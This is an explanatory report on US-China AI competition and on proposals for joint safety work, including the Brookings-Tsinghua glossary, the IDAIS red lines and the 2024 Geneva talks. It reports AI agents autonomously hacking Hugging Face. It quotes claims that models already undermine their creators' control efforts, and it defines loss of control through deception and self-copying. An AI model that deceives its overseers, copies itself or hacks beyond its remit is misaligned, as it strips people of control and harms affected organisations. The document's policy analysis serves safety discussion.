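# US-China coordination on AI safety: the proposals, the arguments, and whether dialogue can ease the AI race

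## What are the United States and China racing for, and what could they coordinate on?

The United States and China are competing to build AI, and they make nearly all of the world's most capable systems. Since about 2019, researchers and former officials have proposed that the two countries discuss the technology's dangers and perhaps act together on them. The idea lost support in Washington after 2024 but returned in 2026, when the two presidents agreed to an official dialogue on AI. The proposals range from agreeing on what terms mean to checking each other's AI development. Much of the argument about them depends on how close the race is and what each side thinks it would lose by coming second.

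### How far apart are they?

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading ones. China's developers are technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and startups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. Most of them publish their models' weights, the numbers a model consists of after training, so that anyone can download and run the models. These "open-weight" models have users all over the world but earn little money. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

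Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated a gap of eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In July CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, then about a month old, to be roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, about six months before the Zhipu model. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

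These figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and the best American model had 1,503 points to the best Chinese model's 1,464. Expressing that gap as a percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That is only a slight preference among ordinary users, and it is a poor guide to how the models compare on hard tasks. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

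CAISI borrowed its method from exam statistics, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting that formula to the results gives each model a score, and on CAISI's scale 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds. CAISI measures the lag as the number of months since American models reached the Chinese model's score.

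The choice of tests matters at least as much as the formula. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro appeared level with American models only two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some private ones, so that developers had less chance to prepare. DeepSeek's model scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, but 44% to 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

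Other figures compare open models with closed ones, which is a slightly different comparison. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models in 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Opinion about who leads in AI swings more than the measurements do. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one kind of coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another test,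 which required turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average.

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 3%, the smallest yet, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure rests on a single benchmark, where the top scores were 83.4 and 81.1. By late November the best American model scored 65 on a broader index and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which says the lag could grow to nine months. The testers had changed that index in the preceding weeks in ways that set Chinese models back slightly, so part of the difference comes from those changes. In December ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese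 AI?* estimated a lag of six to seven months between public releases. It suggests adding about two more, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Six to nine months is probably a fair estimate for the end of 2026, with a wider gap on long, difficult tasks and almost none in everyday chat.

Much of this lag comes from a shortage of computing power, which is partly due to American policy. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and some AI services to China. The first Trump administration began the chip controls in 2020, and the Biden administration expanded them four times (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Chinese firms partly got around the controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia,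 but the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on that too in autumn 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the top Chinese labs, including rented chips. Having less computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run, how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. The controls also make diplomacy harder, because many Chinese analysts doubt that a country restricting their access to chips would propose safety talks for the sake of safety (Geopolitechs, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*).

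Distillation narrows the gap. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The evidence for the second number is thin, so it is better read as a sign that distillation helps a lot than as a measurement. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Anthropic thinks its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% or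 more, though it expects distillers to find ways round those defences.

### What makes it a race

Two countries developing AI are racing when each speeds up, and may cut safety work, for fear that the other will get ahead. Testing a new model for dangerous behaviour takes time, and fixing any problems takes longer still. A developer that believes a rival is close behind fears losing its lead during that time, so it tests less and releases sooner. The rival sees the earlier release and does the same. Neither gains on the other, and both countries are left with systems that nobody has tested properly.

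The pressure shows in American politics, where people in Washington now weigh safety measures by how many months of delay they would cause. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release two new Anthropic models safely when GLM-5.2 appeared and, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported, set off a new argument about how fast China was catching up. The worry, as Geopolitechs explains it, is that if Washington requires a review before each release and Beijing does not, Chinese models will gain on American ones during each review. None of this proves that any company has cut a particular test.

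Fear is enough to drive the race, whether or not the facts support it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. No one had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied "the larger, the better". If she is right, a better estimate of how far China lags will not calm anyone by itself.

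People who say America must win the AI race often don't say what it would win. One contest is for commercial markets, where China does well on price and on downloads of its open models but poorly on revenue. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst expects that China's AI industry may stay unprofitable until 2030. Coming second in a market is a setback, but a survivable one because several companies can share a market.

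In military use, the United States and China are competing for better intelligence, planning, weapons and cyberattacks. A high benchmark score does not determine who leads, because an army that uses a slightly older model well may be ahead of one that has the best model but makes little use of it. The stakes are higher than in commerce, and neither side will readily show the other its progress.

The third contest is for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that programs well enough could help build its successor, which could then build the next one even faster. On this view, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Anyone who believes this has the strongest reason to hurry, even though these systems would be the hardest to control. People disagree about whether Beijing is in this race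 at all.

Qian argues that Americans confuse these contests and take Chinese strength in one as a sign that China will win another. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but training frontier models also requires advanced chips, which China is short of. Because the contests are separate, an agreement to go slowly towards superintelligence need not stop either country from selling the chatbots it already has.

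### What they could coordinate on

Rivals have reason to coordinate on dangers that each would handle worse alone. According to Geopolitechs, the Wall Street Journal reported before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026 that AI talks might cover attacks by non-state groups using powerful open-source tools, AI models that behave unexpectedly, and autonomous military systems. These match the three dangers that recur in this debate.

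The most immediate danger is misuse by criminals and terrorists, who might use AI to break into power grids or help make biological weapons. Each country depends on the other's precautions, because if only one restricts access to its most dangerous models, criminals can use the other's. Open weights make this worse, because people who run a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were weak to begin with, and did not stop it from trying to develop attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

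Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Both countries acknowledged this danger, along with misuse, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British-hosted summit in 2023, though most governments then saw loss of control as an abstract worry. The Straits Times reported that calls for independent safety tests grew more urgent after a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. An agent that can break into one company's systems can do so across a border, and the country attacked would have had no part in testing the agent.

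AI could also cause military escalation by mistake. Suppose an AI system damages a Chinese network without anyone in Washington having ordered it. Officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and they might guess wrong. The same could happen with an autonomous drone or a faulty warning system. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which addresses the worst case but not the others. Escalation is a danger because the two countries are rivals, whereas misuse and loss of control would threaten both even if they were friends.

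Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) define three terms for joint action in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, while admitting that scholars have not settled on how to use them. Coordination means that parties recognise shared views or pursue agreed aims separately, as when ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI in Seoul. Collaboration means working together on shared aims, as when British and American testers examine a model together. Cooperation covers both. Coordination is easier to ask of the United States and China than collaboration, since each can keep its laboratories closed to the other.

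Diplomats also separate talks by who takes part. Official talks, or Track I, are meetings between governments, such as the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial talks, or Track II, bring together researchers, former officials or company staff who do not speak for their governments. These participants can suggest ideas that no government has approved, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

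The proposals themselves run from cheap to very demanding:

1. A shared vocabulary, so that both sides mean the same thing by "AI safety", which at present they often do not.
2. An exchange of testing methods, for example for biological risks, without handing over the models.
3. Incident warnings, in which one government alerts or questions the other about a serious AI event; Washington proposed such a system in September 2026.
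4. Agreed red lines, meaning capabilities or uses that neither side will develop or allow, such as AI that copies itself autonomously or deceives regulators.
5. Verified limits on development, under which both countries restrain the building of more capable models and each can check that the other complies.

Each country has to reveal more as the list goes on. Agreeing on a glossary requires them to reveal nothing, while checking a limit on development may require access to training data, model weights and code. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts already worry that joint testing, a much smaller step, could become a channel for spying. If the countries make a promise without giving each other access to check it, they reveal little, but each may have no way of knowing whether the other is keeping it.

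## What did researchers propose, and what did their unofficial meetings produce?

Researchers began with the easiest of these steps, a shared vocabulary. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing started an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security. The two teams soon noticed that they often used the same words for different things. In 2023 computer scientists from China and the West began a second series of meetings on whether advanced AI could escape human control, and published demands to governments and AI companies. Both series were still going in 2026.

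### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds of the dialogue by June 2026. The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, says the dialogue involves nearly 40 experts.

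Several of the Americans have worked in government. Ryan Hass worked on China in Barack Obama's White House, and Colin Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden. The Chinese participants are mostly university scholars, such as Xiao Qian and Dong Ting of Tsinghua.

The experts wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI in its armed forces, and whether both could accept the same limits. By April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they had agreed that AI-enabled weapons must follow the laws of war, including the requirements that armies distinguish fighters from civilians and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that people should keep "appropriate" oversight of such weapons, and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

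The word "appropriate" obscures a good deal of disagreement between the two teams, who define autonomous weapons differently. The American experts use the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator could override it. The Chinese experts, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), quote their government's narrower category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human control for its whole mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways people cannot predict. Any weapon that can be switched off falls outside that category, so the two countries could agree to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons while giving up almost nothing that either army wants.

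The teams decided to keep such differences visible. When they discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they chose to put each side's definitions next to the other's in the joint glossary rather than look for common definitions, which would probably have been too vague to use. They published the first versions in August 2024 and added nine terms about risk and escalation in March 2025. Dong told China Daily that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently".

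The American and Chinese definitions of a more recent entry, "loss of control", only partly match. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts define it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them, improves itself or copies itself. Li Qiang, a military lawyer, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li notes that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition, and proposes that people have lost control if they cannot effectively oversee an AI system and intervene, or if the system fails to pursue the aims they gave it. The first condition is close to the American view, but the second could include many ordinary malfunctions.

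Li also lists a case that the American definition leaves out, in which extremists use an AI system to learn how to build nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. Americans would normally call that misuse. If a chatbot explained to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, Li would count that as a loss of control, but the American experts probably would not, because the chatbot did what its user told it to do. If the two governments promised to warn each other about any loss of control, they would be promising to report different events. That seems to me a good reason to define terms before signing anything.

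### An essay and two private meetings

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought better-known people into the debate. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They argued that the United States and China were the only two AI superpowers and had little time to agree on limits. They drew on the history of nuclear arms control but did not think the same approach would work for AI. Private companies build AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles, because anyone can copy it. AI also changes much faster than diplomats can negotiate.

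Despite the title, the first steps Kissinger and Allison proposed were modest. They wanted Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss how each saw the dangers, what each was doing to prevent catastrophic uses at home, and how each would stop domestic companies from exporting the risk. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise both leaders. For the longer term, they suggested an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. A month later, Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI, which met once, in Geneva in May 2024.

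In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates in conflicts, arranged the meetings, and the White House knew about them. The talks included people who build frontier models, who were mostly absent from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The participants published no joint statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings changed anything.

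### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meet in private but publish what they agree on. Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons.

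The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. All but a few of the 19 signatories were academics. In their statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they called AI safety "a global public good" and asked governments to "rein in reckless competition". They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund outside safety research in the same proportion.

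Companies could easily have met the one-third target on paper by counting much of their normal work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways and also makes it a better product. The demand would have needed an agreed definition of safety research and an auditor.

**Beijing, March 2024.** Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had recently left Google, joined the second meeting. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The signatories also included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. They agreed on five red lines:

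1. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross the other four lines.

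Enforcing the other lines depends on the fifth, because a model that can fool its testers could cross any of them unnoticed. The scientists wanted developers to be responsible for showing that a model would not cross the lines.

The lines are clearer than most statements about AI, but each contains a word that someone would have to define, such as "unduly" or "serious". OpenAI's agents came close to crossing the fourth line, and may have crossed it, when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No government had adopted the lines, so they led to no action.

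On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' description, and polite enthusiasm commits an official to very little.

The third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, dealt with what would need to be in place before anyone could rely on red lines. About 30 people signed its statement, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie. They proposed international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. They also wanted developers of advanced AI to give much fuller assurances that their systems were safe.

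Third, the scientists proposed more funding for safety research, including research on how governments could verify each other's promises and developers' safety claims. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) lists independent audits among the methods. By asking for this research, the scientists conceded that nobody yet knew how to do the verification well enough.

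**Shanghai, July 2025.** The fourth meeting was about deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". That changed the argument for red lines, which in Beijing had been mostly about future systems. They wanted governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards. They again asked for global red lines, now with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers need not add safeguards later.

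Hinton, Yao and Bengio signed, as did Bowman and a co-founder of the Chinese startup StepFun. Another signatory was Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body with direct ties to the Chinese government. The group again took its statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

The four founders attended the latest meeting, held at the Royal Society in London on April 17–19, 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society* (2026) contains the full statement, which focused on misuse rather than loss of control. The scientists expected that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely, and that misuse in biology would follow more slowly.

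They addressed their demands to leading AI countries, naming the United States and China in particular:

- Each country should build its own capacity to test frontier models for dangerous hacking and biological skills.
- Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delay before release. A legal compact should set these rules, because voluntary promises are not enough.
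- Developers should let trusted defenders use a powerful model first, so that they can repair software flaws before attackers find them.
- Governments should share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders.
- Developers of open-weight models should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since they cannot recall a model after release.
- Companies that make DNA to order should have to screen their orders.

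Earlier statements relied heavily on new international institutions, but most of the London list is work that each country can do at home. The main exception is sharing attack data. The scientists had moved from collaboration towards coordination, as defined above. This makes the list easier for rivals to accept, and neither country has to wait for the other.

### The Singapore Consensus

A third country can host both sides so that neither has to. In April 2025 Singapore held a conference on AI safety research, and in June the participants published the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). According to Li, it had 88 signatories from 11 countries. The planning committee included Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who also signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

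The document is a research agenda and, unlike the IDAIS statements, makes no demands. It divides safety research into three parts: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring systems after release so that people can intervene. It commits nobody to anything, which is probably why so many people could sign it. But it shows that Chinese and Western scientists agree fairly well on which technical problems are unsolved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and CAICT.

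### How the talks are supposed to reach governments

In theory, experts from both countries who know what their own officials might accept can try out a proposal in private. If the other side dislikes it, both governments can say it was never theirs. If the other side likes it, the experts describe it to officials at home, who may ignore it, adopt part of it or raise it in official talks.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says unofficial talks give governments "total deniability". Officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of one problem, so outsiders can do that work for them. Edelman adds that a UN group of experts on cybersecurity operated in much the same way, and that governments were free to walk away from what it produced.

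The route to government is shorter in China, where many of the participants work at institutions close to the state. In the United States, it depends more on legislators and on former officials who still know people in government. On April 30, 2026, for example, Xue Lan and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke about existential risk at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges*, 2026). A senator can draw attention to a proposal but cannot negotiate with Beijing.

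Participants also learn things that never appear in a statement. One person who has joined some of these meetings, and who writes Geopolitechs, was impressed by how well some American experts knew Chinese AI policy. Participants can also raise ideas that would be strange for a government to propose first. Some Americans, for example, have suggested that both countries build a fixed shutdown mechanism into frontier systems.

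Hass says that some rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue seemed to achieve nothing, while others moved forward suddenly. This uneven progress and the secrecy of the talks make them hard to judge from outside. If a conversation succeeds, an official may adopt an idea from it and never mention where it came from.

### Did anyone adopt the proposals?

The agreement on nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a result of the unofficial meetings. Experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had agreed by April 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle that November. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* lists the experts' agreement among the dialogue's main contributions.

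The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having caused the agreement, but does not prove it. The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear policy, so the American side had nothing to learn. If the talks mattered, it was probably because they showed each side that the other could accept the principle, which would still be useful. I'd guess that the dialogue made the agreement somewhat easier, and that the leaders might well have reached it anyway.

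The most direct claim that the IDAIS statements influenced policy comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says that many governments, "including China", have used the statements as a source for policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know but has an interest in saying so, and doesn't name a particular rule in the quotation.

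Chinese policy documents do contain similar ideas. The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Li Qiang quotes in the glossary, describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. These dangers are close to the first two Beijing red lines, but the framework describes them without forbidding them. In July 2026 Xi called for early warning and emergency response on AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Venice signatories had asked for emergency preparations two years earlier. But these worries were common among AI researchers long before IDAIS existed, so Chinese officials could have learned of them from other sources.

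The evidence for a broader, slower influence is better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the origins of China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes to a few worried scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures helped make safety a legitimate policy subject in China by taking part in the Bletchley summit and signing an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On this account, respected Chinese scientists publicly taking the problem seriously mattered more than any particular demand.

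Companies have done less, and no leading developer has announced that it spends a third of its research budget on safety. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, before the Ditchley meeting, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team doing this research within a year. Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, joined 15 other companies two months later in promising to set limits on acceptable risk. That pledge was a step towards what the scientists wanted, although the British and South Korean governments had organised it.

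It is easy to give the scientists too much credit for the US government's plan, in spring 2026, to discuss AI with China. On April 24, five days after the London meeting ended, a US Treasury official said the coming Trump-Xi summit would cover AI, including threats from non-state groups, which was also the scientists' subject. Geopolitechs thinks the main cause may have been Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. The scientists and the Treasury were probably reacting to the same advances in AI hacking.

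### Why so little gets through

Li's explanation for the American side is that the researchers and the policymakers belong to different professions. Private foundations that care about AI safety pay for the unofficial talks. The think tanks that brief Congress on AI get much of their money from government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and they focus on keeping the US ahead of China. Few people work in both groups. Even the glossary, the most practical product of the talks, has no formal way to reach the US agency that sets technical standards.

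Chinese experts have almost the opposite problem. They work closer to officials, which helps them pass ideas upwards but makes foreigners doubt their independence. An American who hears a proposal from a researcher at a state-linked institute cannot easily tell whether it is the researcher's own view or the government's. This can be useful when the American wants a hint of whether officials approve, but it is less useful for a joint scientific assessment.

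The two sides also bring different concerns to the meetings. Geopolitechs reports that in the meetings its author attended, Chinese policymakers and people from companies mostly wanted to discuss American chip restrictions, the registration of AI models, content rules, and copyright, while Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and AI agents that might get out of control. Some Chinese participants asked why a country without a comprehensive federal AI law should lead the conversation on safety. The IDAIS scientists agree more easily, partly because most were already worried about extreme risks when they came. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the two governments would accept.

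Agreement may also have been easier because most of the people who would have to test models, delay releases or spend a third of a budget on safety did not sign. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, and neither did any serving US official. People from Zhipu and ByteDance did sign, and Bowman of Anthropic signed twice.

The rivalry between the two countries affects even their unofficial talks. Chinese think tanks and technology companies met American counterparts again shortly before the September 2026 summit, as Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in *Why do America and China differ over AI risks?* Participants on both sides feared very powerful systems might escape control. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging American labs to slow down while the United States kept its lead by restricting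 China's access to chips. Xiao Qian, whose institute had taken part in the talks, said Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed, and that there now seemed to be less room for cooperation than they had expected.

To repair the connection, Li proposes liaison staff at standards agencies, government jobs for people from the unofficial talks, and regular briefings for officials. Such hiring has worked in Britain, where Jade Leung moved from an Oxford research centre on AI governance to a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. All three measures would help most when officials already want to cooperate but lack good ideas. They would have helped less in Washington in 2025, because the new administration had its own ideas and did not give safety talks with China high priority.

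## Why did these proposals lose prominence after 2024?

For about a year from November 2023, the American and Chinese governments took up some ideas from the unofficial meetings. Then Washington lost interest. The obvious explanation is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. Other explanations include DeepSeek's progress, lobbying by AI companies, a harder line on China among people who worry about AI risk, a disappointing meeting in Geneva, and a general loss of trust. Each implies different times for interest to have fallen and recovered, so the actual dates help to tell them apart.

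### The official talks of 2023 and 2024

The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports that China signed the Bletchley Declaration in early November 2023 alongside the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries. Two weeks later Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI.

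The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, The Japan Times (2024) reported, and each government then published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) mentions concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but gives no examples. The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, mentions a "stern stance" on American restrictions and calls for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. UN leadership would suit Beijing because it could sideline the United States, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). The two summaries agreed on little except that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

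Americans usually blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Washington refused to trade chips for promises about safety. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed the worry about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's team, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage.

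This account comes almost entirely from Americans, and it is too simple. A diplomat, Yang Tao, led the Chinese delegation, but it also included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and was co-led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Chhabra was one of the people behind the chip controls of October 2022, according to a WIRED investigation cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The makeup of the American delegation helps explain why Chinese officials wanted to talk about chips.

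Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives two further reasons for the poor result. Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. They were also less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was coming soon, so the dangers that most worried the Americans seemed abstract to them.

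Official contact on AI continued after Geneva. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

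That statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* in Mint. To agree to it, China had to differ publicly from Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere. But the statement didn't change either country's behaviour. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the negotiations were about when and how to announce that restraint.

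The dispute over chips continued at the same meeting. Xi criticised "small yard, high fences", a phrase for the American policy of guarding a few technologies tightly. WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* reports that Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep the controls.

### How Washington backed away

The United States first stepped back from coordination while Biden was still president. In November 2024, the month of the Lima meeting, it hosted the launch of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. China had no such institute at the time, but that did not necessarily rule it out, because the founding members included what MacCarthy and Schonander call "similar government offices".

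Under Trump the steps came faster. China Focus gives the main dates:

- January 20, 2025: within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety. The order that replaced it three days later had the title "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
- February 11: the United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Sixty-one countries and blocs did.
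- June 3: the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI, the testing centre whose name now mentions standards and innovation instead of safety.
- July 23: the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.
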